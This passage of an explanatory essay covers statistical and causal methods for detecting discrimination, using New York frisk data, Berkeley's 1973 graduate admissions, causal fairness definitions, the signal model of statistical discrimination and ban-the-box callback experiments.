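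Race may also have helped create the suspicion that an officer records by ticking the box, though the method doesn't depend on that. Even if Black pedestrians did make more such movements, frisking people for them would still be a poor way to find weapons. Jung and colleagues had already left hair and eye colour out of the ordinary regression because they were obvious proxies for race, so the bias came from controls that many analysts would have thought reasonable.

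The 2019 version also includes a simulation of police stops in which the true disparities are known. The chance of a frisk depended on the recorded facts but not on race, yet Black and Hispanic pedestrians had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked, respectively, compared with equally risky white pedestrians. Ordinary regression found almost no difference between the groups, which was correct as a measure of direct weight on race. Risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true gaps at equal risk.

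In the real data, officers paid little attention to risk. They frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time, and only 1.7% of all frisks found a weapon. Jung and colleagues say police could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks by concentrating on the people most likely to have one.

### What the method assumes

The calculation treats the risk of a weapon as the only legitimate reason for a frisk. That is close to the law, which allows frisks only for the officer's safety, but officers don't have to frisk everyone they are allowed to. Jung and colleagues suggest that officers who are short of time might frisk only the riskiest people. If officers are busier in some neighbourhoods than others, this could produce a racial gap with a reasonable explanation. In the 2019 version, Jung and colleagues also consider a more controversial argument, that frisking low-risk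 people in high-crime areas deters others from carrying weapons.

An analyst who accepts one of these arguments might add location to the regression alongside risk. But this can bring back the bias that the method was meant to remove. Suppose 2% of the people stopped in each of two precincts have weapons, but officers frisk 70% of them in the first precinct and 40% in the second, for no good reason. If 80% of group B's stops and 20% of group A's are in the first precinct, officers frisk 64% of group B and 46% of group A. The gap at equal risk is 18 points. Adding precinct to the regression reduces it to zero, just as conditioning on area removed the lender's gap.

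When Jung and colleagues controlled for precinct and type of location, the odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians and stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians. Differences in policing between places therefore can't explain the disparity for Black pedestrians. The fall for Hispanic pedestrians is harder to interpret. Precincts where police stopped more Hispanic people may have had a sound reason to frisk more, or the control may have hidden part of an unjustified disparity, and the regression would give the same number in either case.

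The 2026 supplement instead divides the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the people stopped. The disparities are broadly similar in all three, but less certain than for the city as a whole. In the precincts where at least 97% of stops involved non-white people, large errors in the risk estimates (0.7 percentage points on average) could mean that the true disparity runs in the opposite direction, or that it is about ten times as large as estimated.

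The method also needs a fairly recorded outcome. A weapon found in a frisk is about as good as such records get, although an officer who searches one group more thoroughly will find more of its weapons. Records in other fields are less reliable. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note that developers in hiring, university admissions and content moderation typically train models on past human evaluations. If managers have underrated Black employees, a model trained on those ratings will underestimate how well Black applicants would perform. The audit would then compare them with white applicants who are actually weaker, and could find no gap where there is a large one. Jung and colleagues say that in college admissions it isn't even clear which outcome an analyst should use.

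Nobody knows which of the people officers didn't frisk had weapons, so the model assumes they were as likely to have one as frisked people with the same recorded facts. This could easily be wrong. Someone who gives strange answers to an officer's questions may be more likely both to have a weapon and to get frisked, and the form may not capture what was strange about the answers. The model would then overstate the risk of the people officers didn't frisk. If officers relied on such cues mostly with white pedestrians, part of the 15-point gap would come from this error.

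In the third step, Jung and colleagues tested how much this matters by calculating the smallest and largest disparities possible if the risk estimates were off by a given amount on average but still matched the share of frisks that found weapons in each group. To choose a realistic amount, they deleted 20 items from the forms, such as whether the person fitted a description or changed direction on seeing the officer, and estimated everyone's risk again. The estimates moved by 0.7 percentage points on average, which is a lot when only 1.7% of frisks find a weapon. With errors of that size, the disparity would still be at least 7.5 points for both groups.

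I find this reassuring only up to a point.

The test assumes that what officers saw but didn't record was no more informative than those 20 items combined. That seems plausible for New York, where officers frisked people often and rarely found anything. Officers with excellent private information would have found more weapons. Jung and colleagues also explain why unrecorded facts often matter less than one might expect. To change the result much, a fact has to be common, and related to race, to risk and to the decision to frisk. A suspicious object, for example, is a good sign of a weapon but is rare.

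These results concern people the police had already stopped. Bias in choosing whom to stop is a separate problem, and the lower weapon rates among Black and Hispanic pedestrians are weak evidence that officers stopped them with less reason for suspicion.

### When the curves cross

A single figure such as 15 points averages over people at different levels of risk. Jung and colleagues found that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians at every level of risk, so the choice of average affects only the size of those disparities. But the disparity between Black and Hispanic pedestrians changed direction with risk. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often among low-risk people and Black pedestrians more often among high-risk people.

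In such a case, the average can show either group being frisked more often, depending on the mix of risk levels among the people stopped. Suppose officers frisk 50% of low-risk people in group A and 55% in group B, but 80% of high-risk people in group A and 70% in group B. If four-fifths of all the people stopped are low-risk, officers frisk group B 2 percentage points more often on average at equal risk. If half are low-risk, they frisk group A 2.5 percentage points more often, even though their behavior is the same in both cases.

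The groups may also differ in how many of their members are high-risk. If most of group B is low-risk and most of group A is high-risk, then officers frisk most people in each group more often than equally risky members of the other group. Jung and colleagues know of no court that has settled what disparate impact means in this situation. An auditor can at least publish the whole curve, so readers can see which group is worse off at each level of risk.

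### Searches in California

Risk-adjusted regression requires detailed records about each person, which auditors often don't have. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a test that uses only two rates for each group: how often the decision-maker acts, and how often the action succeeds. In lending, these are the approval rate and the repayment rate among approved borrowers.

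Approval rates and success rates can each mislead when used alone. A group may have a lower approval rate because more of its applicants are likely to default. Success rates, which the economist Gary Becker proposed as a test, can differ even when a lender holds both groups to the same standard, a weakness Browne and Tootell described in their reply about foreclosures. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but approved borrowers repay 71% of the time in one group and 64% in the other because the first group has more very safe applicants. Becker's test would wrongly indicate that the lender had held the first group to a higher standard.

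Gaebler and Goel prove that, under one main assumption, at least one of the two rates must correctly indicate which group faces the higher standard. Suppose a lender's standard for group B is no higher than its standard for group A. If group B is safer overall, the lender will approve at least as large a share of its applicants. If group B is riskier, its approved borrowers can't repay more often than group A's. So if group B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the lender must be holding it to a higher standard. For police searches, the corresponding evidence of discrimination is that officers search a group more often but find contraband less often.

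The combined test assumes that group B's share of applicants either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk falls. This assumption can fail when lenders find it easier to tell good applicants from bad ones in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example where a lender applies the same 50% standard to everyone, but approves 38% of one group, with a repayment rate of 67%, and 50% of the other, with a repayment rate of 62%. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination. They checked the assumption with data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police stops, and it held approximately in all four. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination, although it sometimes gave no answer.

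The test has no control variables that could hide a disparity, and it doesn't require guessing what officers would have found on people they didn't search. But it shows only whether the standards differ, not by how much. Gaebler and Goel applied it to 2.8 million police stops by 56 law enforcement agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

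## Causal paths: mediators, proxies and resolving variables

Gaebler and Goel's test needs a record of success, such as a repaid loan or a weapon found. University admissions have no obvious equivalent. Many researchers have instead asked how group membership affects a decision, and which of those causal paths are acceptable.

### Berkeley, 1973

In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives admission rates of about 44.2% for men and 34.6% for women.

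In a 1975 study of the figures, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell looked for the departments responsible, since each department chose its own students. They found four that were significantly less likely to admit women and six significantly less likely to admit men. When they pooled the departments' data and adjusted for how hard each department was to get into, women had a small but statistically significant advantage.

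The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Applications from women | Applications from men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
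| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, yet their overall rate was about 14 percentage points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson’s paradox* explains that over half the men applied to departments A and B, which were fairly easy to enter, while over 90% of the women applied to the other four. The University of Pennsylvania calculates that if both sexes had applied to each department in the same proportions, the average admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

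Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole. They blamed upbringing and earlier schooling for steering women towards departments that were harder to get into, in fields that were more crowded and less well funded and that often led to worse jobs.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A causal graph represents this explanation with arrows. One arrow runs from sex to department, because sex influences where people apply. Another runs from department to admission, because some departments are harder to get into. A third runs directly from sex to admission, in case committees treat men and women differently. Department is a *mediator*, meaning that group membership influences it and it influences the outcome.

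The *total effect* of sex is the change in the chance of admission when sex changes, along with everything that depends on it. The *direct effect* is the change when sex changes but the department stays the same. The *indirect effect* is the change when only the department changes, to what it would have been for the other sex. The next table shows all three effects for the six departments, calculated by combining each sex's admission rates with each sex's choice of departments.

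| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Men's admission rates | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| Women's admission rates | 51.5% | 30.3% |

The men's actual result is at the top left and the women's at the bottom right, so the total effect of being a woman is a loss of 14 points. The direct effect depends on whose choice of departments the analyst holds fixed. If the women had kept their choices but faced the men's admission rates, they would still have had a 30.3% chance, so the direct effect for them is zero and the whole loss comes from the choice of department. If the men had kept their choices but faced the women's rates, they would have gained 7 points, mainly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men.

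Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, described the zero in that calculation as the result of a thought experiment in which women keep their department preferences but change the sex on the application form. He calls this the *natural direct effect*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, distinguish it from the *controlled direct effect*. To find that effect, one imagines making everyone apply to the same department, such as mathematics, and then changing the sex on the form, so each department has its own controlled effect. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the natural effect can be zero even when one department favours men and another favours women, because the two biases cancel.

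Conditioning on department measures the direct effect, provided that nothing unrecorded influences both where people apply and whether they get in. When effects are linear, the short regression in the omitted-variable formula gives the total effect, the long regression gives the direct effect, and the difference between them is the indirect effect. A regression that controls for department can therefore show whether committees put direct weight on sex, but not whether the university should be held responsible for the other 14 points.

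### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) builds that judgement into its definitions. It treats every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision as suspect unless someone justifies it. It calls a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if at least one directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

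They also define a more permissive approach, in which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a *proxy*. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that the analyst labels as one, usually because it is closely correlated with the attribute and should not affect the decision. A person's name is an example. If a directed path from the attribute to the decision passes through a proxy, the decision exhibits *potential* proxy discrimination. It is only potential because the effects of several paths may cancel. A decision exhibits no *proxy discrimination* if, for all values p and q,

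Pr(decision | do(proxy = p)) = Pr(decision | do(proxy = q)).

The "do" means that someone sets the proxy to that value for everyone, which is different from selecting the people who already have it.

Suppose that Berkeley's departments ignored sex, so that sex affected admission only through the applicant's choice of department. If department is a resolving variable, there is no unresolved discrimination. If department is a proxy, the same path is potential proxy discrimination. The test for actual proxy discrimination is whether the admission rate would change if every applicant were sent to department F instead of department A. If they fared like the people who really applied there, about 64% would get into A and about 6% into F. The university would therefore fail badly when department is treated as a proxy, with the same admission decisions that pass when it is treated as a resolving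 variable.

Admissions would be free of proxy discrimination only if every department admitted the same share of applicants, however many places it had. Few people who object to the steering of women would ask for that. They might want the university to fund more places in crowded fields, or schools to teach more girls mathematics, but the definition of proxy discrimination doesn't account for either remedy. It suits a variable like a name, which should not affect anyone's outcome, better than it suits a choice of subject.

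An analyst has to choose the labels using information from outside the data, and even then the data may not show whether a decision is fair. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed frequencies can determine, in general, whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. They construct two causal graphs that produce the same data. In one, group membership affects the prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other it affects the prediction along a path that avoids that variable.

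Zaman's *Simpson's Paradox* gives a simpler example of the same difficulty. A university admits people purely on their test scores, and sex is related to both scores and choice of department. With suitable numbers, its admission table would match that of a university whose departments set different standards and treated men and women differently. An auditor with only the table would see discrimination even though every department had applied the same rule.

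### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Other definitions start from the individual. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, a predictor Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

Pr(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

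Here A is the protected attribute and X is everything else on record. Both sides describe the same person, who really belongs to group a and has record x. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the person's record to infer their background characteristics, meaning the causes of the record that lie outside the causal model.
2. Change the person's group.
3. Work out what the rest of the record, and then the decision, would have been for someone with the same background.

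A woman who applied to department F had a 7% chance of admission. If she would have applied to department A had she been a man, her chance would have been 62%. The admissions system is then counterfactually unfair to her even if both departments ignore sex, because the definition allows her department to change with her sex. Calling department a resolving variable makes no difference, since counterfactual fairness counts every causal path from sex to admission.

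Kusner and colleagues didn't want that result for Berkeley. They judged the gap acceptable if applicants chose their own departments, writing that "free-will overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" led to that choice. So they added a version of their definition that holds some variables at their real values and counts only the paths someone has declared unfair.

The general form is *path-specific fairness*. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, define it as

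E[D with A changed to a′ along the paths in Π | W] = E[D | W],

where D is the decision, Π is the set of unfair paths and W is the set of facts on which the comparison conditions. Changing a person's group along the unfair paths alone must leave the average decision unchanged for people with the same W. If Π contains every path and W contains every recorded fact, this is the same as counterfactual fairness.

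For the women who applied to Berkeley's six largest departments, changing sex along the direct path alone leaves the admission rate at 30.3%, so the decisions pass the fairness test if the comparison covers all the women together. Also changing it along the path through department raises the rate to 44.5%, and the decisions no longer pass. One reason to count both paths, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), is that women may apply to some departments less often because society openly or covertly discourages them. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell believed something close to this had happened.

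Whether the path through department is considered fair also changes what an individual applicant can claim. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), the calculation of how a rejected woman would have fared as a man keeps her real department if that path is fair. Otherwise, it uses an estimate of where she would have applied as a man.

The table gives the verdict on Berkeley under each definition, on the assumption that departments ignored sex.

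| Definition | Department is an acceptable influence | Department is an unacceptable influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved or proxy discrimination | None | Present |
| Path-specific fairness | Fair | Unfair |
| Counterfactual fairness | Unfair | Unfair |

The columns differ only in the assumed reason women applied where they did. Interviews with applicants or records of their teachers' advice might support one assumption over the other, but counts of applications and admissions can't.

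Counterfactual fairness gives the same result in both columns because it is close to demographic parity, a much older rule that requires equal average predictions and so a raw gap of zero. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The original paper by Kusner and colleagues proves that parity follows if the analyst can work out the relevant background characteristics exactly from the record, and says that it need not follow otherwise. The dispute makes little difference for Berkeley, because Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates there.

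Bhadane and colleagues also compare four definitions that all treat department as an acceptable basis for differences in admission. One is based on whether the causal graph has a direct arrow from sex to admission, and the others on individual counterfactuals, the effects of interventions, and admission rates within departments. These are different ideas of fairness, but if department and admission have no hidden common cause, the same statistical test works for all four, which is to check whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell made this comparison in 1975. The causal definitions make its assumptions explicit, but they don't provide a way to learn more from the data.

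### When conditioning creates bias

Controlling for a variable is least controversial when the variable is a *confounder*, meaning that it comes before both things the analyst is comparing and influences them. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine an automated system that fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year with low scores and 5.8% of those whose classes started with high scores. The raw gap is zero, but it hides a bias, because a school's neighbourhood affects both its pupils' scores and the system's decisions. Controlling for neighbourhood, by giving rich and poor ones equal weight in both groups, produces firing rates of 13% for teachers with low-scoring classes and 4.4% for the rest.

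Department is a different kind of variable, because sex influences which department people apply to. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis because comparing men and women within departments can mislead if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in.

Suppose a department admits 60% of strong men and 20% of weak men, but only 50% of strong women and 10% of weak women. Half the men who apply are strong, compared with three-quarters of the women, because discouragement keeps many weaker women from applying. The department therefore admits 40% of each sex. The discouragement has hidden the department's discrimination, since a woman's chance of admission is still 10 points lower than an equally strong man's.

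Bhadane and colleagues propose a test that allows for such hidden causes. If committees ignore sex, then sex can affect admission only through department, which puts a limit on the data for each department. The test compares the share of all male applicants to the university who applied to that department and were admitted with the same share for women, and takes the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then adds the two results. If the sum is more than 1, sex has a direct effect on admission.

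In the six-department figures, the highest sum is 0.32, for department C, so the data are compatible with fair committees. But they would have been compatible whatever the committees had done. Only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied to department C, so even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been 0.44, far below the limit. Bhadane and colleagues prove that data within the limit always fit some model without a direct effect. An auditor who allows hidden causes of any strength could therefore never conclude that these departments were unfair. To get a useful result, the auditor has to assume something about how much stronger or weaker one sex's applicants could plausibly be.

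The problem can be worse in police records, which contain only the people whom officers chose to stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) explains that if officers stop members of one group on weaker grounds, the people in the records are not comparable across groups. An analysis of what happens after a stop can then understate racial bias or miss it entirely.

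For example, suppose officers see 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 people in each group behave in a seriously suspicious way. Officers stop all of these people. They also stop 200 people from group B, and nobody from group A, for something trivial.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious reasons | 100 | 100 |
| Officers use force in | 40 | 50 |
| Stops for trivial reasons | 0 | 200 |
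| Officers use force in | 0 | 30 |
| Force per stop | 40% | 27% |
| Force per person seen | 4% | 8% |

Officers use force against group B twice as often per person, and also more often per serious stop. Yet the records make them look gentler towards group B, because the trivial stops lower its average rate of force per stop. Group was unrelated to suspicious behaviour among everyone officers saw, but the choice of whom to stop created a strong relationship among those stopped.

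Controlling for the reason for the stop would solve the problem here, but only if officers recorded it honestly. An officer who stops someone for a trivial reason may well write down a serious one. If the recorded reasons aren't honest, an analyst needs information about people whom officers saw and left alone, or an assumption about how many stops would not have happened if the person stopped had been white.

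An early application of counterfactual fairness shows how easily this is overlooked. Kusner and colleagues fitted a causal model to records of 38,609 men whom New York police stopped in 2014. Officers had arrested 12.1% of the white men and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. The researchers modelled arrests, searches and the use of force as effects of race and a hidden trait, "criminality", which they assumed to be independent of race. Even if criminality were independent of race across the whole city, it would not be among the men stopped if officers needed less reason to stop some groups than others. Kusner and colleagues offered the model only as an illustration and did not claim that it had a solid theoretical basis.

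Jung and colleagues' study of frisks in New York is less prone to this error because they did not assume the groups were alike.

### Can sex be separated from its effects?

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to change a person's sex or race while leaving other things alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake about what sex and race are. In a causal graph, each arrow must stand for a separate mechanism that someone could in principle alter without disturbing the others, a property called *modularity*. Drawing sex and department as separate points on the graph treats sex as a trait that a person has independently of social life, like having size 8 feet, and that then causes other things.

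Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Applied to Berkeley, this would mean that being a woman in 1973 partly consisted in facing certain expectations about what to study. If so, being a woman in a society that steered no women would have been a different social status, not the same status with one cause removed. They add that these social meanings are what make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, and not just an irrational reaction to a bodily feature. They would replace causal graphs with diagrams of what makes up a social group, and then debate which ways of acting on that status are wrongful.

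Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race or sex is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all at once. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. Nilforoshan and colleagues accept that changing someone's race is hard to define, but note that researchers can sometimes change how a decision-maker *perceives* it, for example by changing the name on a job application. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise prefer to intervene on proxies such as names.

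The reply about perception works well for direct effects. A researcher can change the sex on an application form and see what the committee does, without any theory of what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would dispute what the result means, since they believe most interpretations of such experiments repeat the mistake. But the committee would have treated the two forms differently whichever interpretation is right.

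The reply helps much less with the indirect effect. How someone perceives a woman's form doesn't explain why she applied to department F, and no experiment could reveal where she would have applied had she grown up as a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that counterfactual fairness requires choosing which imaginary worlds to compare with the real one. In one, she has the same school and teachers, but the teachers treat her as they treated boys. In another, she has different friends, hobbies and ambitions. Her chance of admission may differ between these worlds, and the admissions data provide no basis for choosing between them.

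### What causal rules can cost

An auditor can use these definitions to measure what has happened. A university could also adopt one as a rule for its decision model, and Nilforoshan and colleagues show that this can have surprising results.

The researchers simulate a college with 100,000 applicants from two racial groups. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both applicants' preparation and their test scores. The college sees only race and test score. It wants to admit students who will graduate, and it may also value diversity. For each of several causal definitions, the researchers find the best policy that satisfies it. In every case, some other policy with the same number of places would produce more graduates and admit more students from the disadvantaged group.

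They then prove that this happens very generally. The theorem covers path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, and two definitions that compare people by what would happen to them if the college admitted or rejected them. It has three main assumptions:

- Everyone with a stake in the policy ranks the applicants within each group in the same order and agrees about which applicants are worth admitting at all. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
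- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly across the population, without large clusters of people who have exactly the same value.
- For path-specific fairness, the facts in W sort people into a finite number of categories, and at least two of these contain members of every group.

Under these conditions, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies the definition has a feasible alternative that all the stakeholders would prefer. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that exceptions exist, but a population drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

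Another theorem covers rules that compare people with identical records. In the simulated college, both counterfactual fairness and a path-specific rule against the influence of opportunities on test scores require admission by lottery. If there are places for 30% of applicants, every applicant has a 30% chance of admission, whatever their score.

Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 90% chance. The rule requires this to equal the average chance of all the people they might have been in the other group. Nobody has more than a 90% chance, so the average can be 90% only if every one of those people has a 90% chance too. In the simulation, a person with any given score might have had any other score if they had belonged to the other group, so everyone in that group must have a 90% chance. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group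 does too.

If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race had no effect on age, the college could consider age. It would then have to admit people by age alone and ignore their scores, which the supporters of these rules did not intend.

The lottery result depends on how race affects scores. If belonging to the disadvantaged group lowered each member's score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy the rule by setting that group's cut-off 50 points lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, but one of the models in Kusner and colleagues' main example assumes them. That model uses data on 21,790 American law students. It treats race and sex as adding a fixed amount to each person's test score and college grades, and predicts first-year grades from what remains. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything,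 including race and sex. So a counterfactually fair model can be useful, but this one's usefulness depends on an assumption that the data can't fully test.

The broader theorem assumes that stakeholders care only about whom the college admits. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to influence a decision along a certain path might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to avoid this, and the theorem doesn't show that this person is mistaken. The policies these stakeholders prefer are also open to objection, because they generally set a different cut-off for each group and so put direct weight on race. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have colleges state how much they value diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results. That still takes causal reasoning, because the college has to predict what will happen to the students it admits and to those it turns away.

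## Information about individuals and reliance on group averages

A college predicting whether applicants will graduate, an employer reading application forms, and a language model given a short description of someone all have incomplete information about the people they assess. *Statistical discrimination* means judging a person partly by the average of their group because of this missing information. Edmund Phelps published the standard economic model of it in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed it further in 1977. Their approach lets researchers calculate how heavily a decision model relies on group membership, and how much that changes when the model gains another covariate.

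### The signal model

Suppose an employer wants to know each applicant's quality, which it can't observe directly. It does see a *signal*, such as a test score, that equals the applicant's quality plus a random error. It also knows the average quality of each group. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the employer's best estimate is

estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × signal.

Here r is the signal's reliability, the share of its variation within a group that comes from real differences in quality:

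r = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

The employer ignores group membership if the signal is perfect (r = 1) and estimates each person at their group's average if the signal is uninformative (r = 0).

Suppose average quality is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and that quality and test error each have a variance of 100 in both groups. Then r is 0.5. If one applicant from each group scores 70 on the test, the employer rates the one from group A at 65 and the one from group B at 60.

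Now the employer adds a second test, with independent errors of the same size. Averaging the two scores halves the error variance to 50, which raises r to 100/150, or two-thirds. Two applicants, one from each group, who both average 70 across the tests get ratings of 66.7 and 63.3, 3.3 points apart. With n such tests the difference is 10/(n + 1), so the employer relies less on group averages with each added test but never ignores them completely.

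Random errors cancel out across a large group, so the average rating stays at 60 in group A and 50 in group B, a difference of 10, however many tests there are. The second test only changes individual ratings within each group. A member of group B whose true quality is 70 gets 60 on average with one test and 63.3 with two. A member whose true quality is 40 drops from 45 to 43.3, because the employer is less likely to mistake a weak applicant for an average one.

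### When the employer ignores group

An employer that can't or won't use group membership has to pull everyone's rating towards the overall average, which is 55 if the groups are the same size. The variance of quality is 100 within each group but 125 among all applicants, because the group means lie 5 points on either side of 55, which adds 25. In the best linear formula, the weight on an applicant's average test score is 125/225, or 0.56, with one test and 125/175, or 0.71, with two. Since the groups' average scores differ by 10 points, their average ratings differ by 5.6 points with one test and 7.1 with two.

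| Measure | Uses group, one test | Uses group, two tests | Ignores group, one test | Ignores group, two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Direct weight on group | 5 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap at equal true quality | 5 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |

For the employer that uses group, the second test reduces both the direct weight on group and the gap at equal quality, but does not change the raw gap. For the employer that ignores group, those two measures are already zero, and the second test widens the raw gap. People who argue that more facts reduce reliance on stereotypes are usually picturing the first employer, while people who argue that more facts introduce disparities are usually picturing the second.

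A second test makes the blind employer's ratings more accurate. With one test, the employer underrates group A by 2.2 points on average and overrates group B by the same amount. The second test cuts both errors to 1.4 points. This is an improvement if the 10-point difference in quality between the groups is real and fairly measured. Otherwise, the second test makes the ratings reflect more of a false or unjust difference.

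### Rules that leave information out

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading essays. When we put numbers into this example, we find that whether the essays help the disadvantaged group depends on which rule the college would use without them.

Suppose the college has 100 places and 200 applicants with good grades, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Applicants who write strong essays have a 90% chance of graduating and the rest have a 50% chance, whatever their group. Half of group A's applicants and a quarter of group B's write strong essays. The table shows the expected results of four rules, with ties broken by lottery.

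| Rule | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Ignore essays, use group | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Read every essay | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Admit group B's strong writers, then hold a lottery for everyone else | 43 | 57 | 69 |

Without the essays, an applicant from group A has a 70% chance of graduating and one from group B has a 60% chance. A college that cares only about graduates would then reject everyone in group B. Reading essays gives group B 40 more places than that policy would, but 10 fewer than the plain lottery.

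The last rule produces more graduates than the lottery and gives group B more places. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some more complex rule must do this. But this one reads essays from only one group, so it uses group membership directly. A college that insists on treating every essay alike has to choose between the lottery's diversity and the extra graduates.

### Banning the box

Many American job applications have a box to tick if the applicant has a criminal conviction. "Ban-the-box" laws forbid employers to ask this on applications, though they can usually check later. Supporters hoped to help people with records and, because convictions are more common among Black men, to narrow racial gaps in employment. Whether a record that depends partly on whom the police arrest should count against anyone is a separate moral question. The signal model suggests that the laws could widen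 racial gaps instead, because an employer that loses a signal goes back to relying on group averages.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after 2015 laws barred employers there from asking about criminal records on applications. They gave the applicants distinctively Black or white names and assigned felony convictions at random. Employers that asked about criminal records called back applicants without a record 63% more often than applicants with one. At employers that removed the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks over Black applicants rose from 7% to 43%.

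An earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), gives the raw callback rates at those employers. After the ban, the employers couldn't see which applicants had criminal records, so it reports one rate per race for that period.

| | White, no record | White, record | Black, no record | Black, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 13.8% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 8.4% |
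| After the ban | 15.0% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

White men with records gained the most, Black men with records gained a little, and Black men without records lost. Callback rates might have changed with the season anyway, so Agan and Starr compared these employers with others whose forms the law didn't affect, mostly because they had never had the box. White applicants' lead in callbacks grew by 3.2 percentage points at employers that removed the box and shrank by about half a point at the others over the same months. The 3.7-point difference is large relative to callback rates of around 10%, but it is only just statistically significant.

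Employers seem to have overestimated the racial difference in convictions when they guessed by race. The 2016 paper cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. If employers had applied those shares to their own earlier callback rates, they would have called back about 13.5% of white applicants and 11.6% of Black ones, a gap of 1.9 points, which is about half the actual gap. The calculation is rough because the shares describe all adults, not young men applying to restaurants and shops. But Agan and Starr also think overestimation is the most likely explanation.

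The experiment's results on education point the same way. Some of the fictitious applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, instead of a diploma. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, having a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Yet it made no difference to callbacks. An employer using the remaining information to predict criminal records as accurately as possible would have given more weight to the GED than to the race suggested by an applicant's name.

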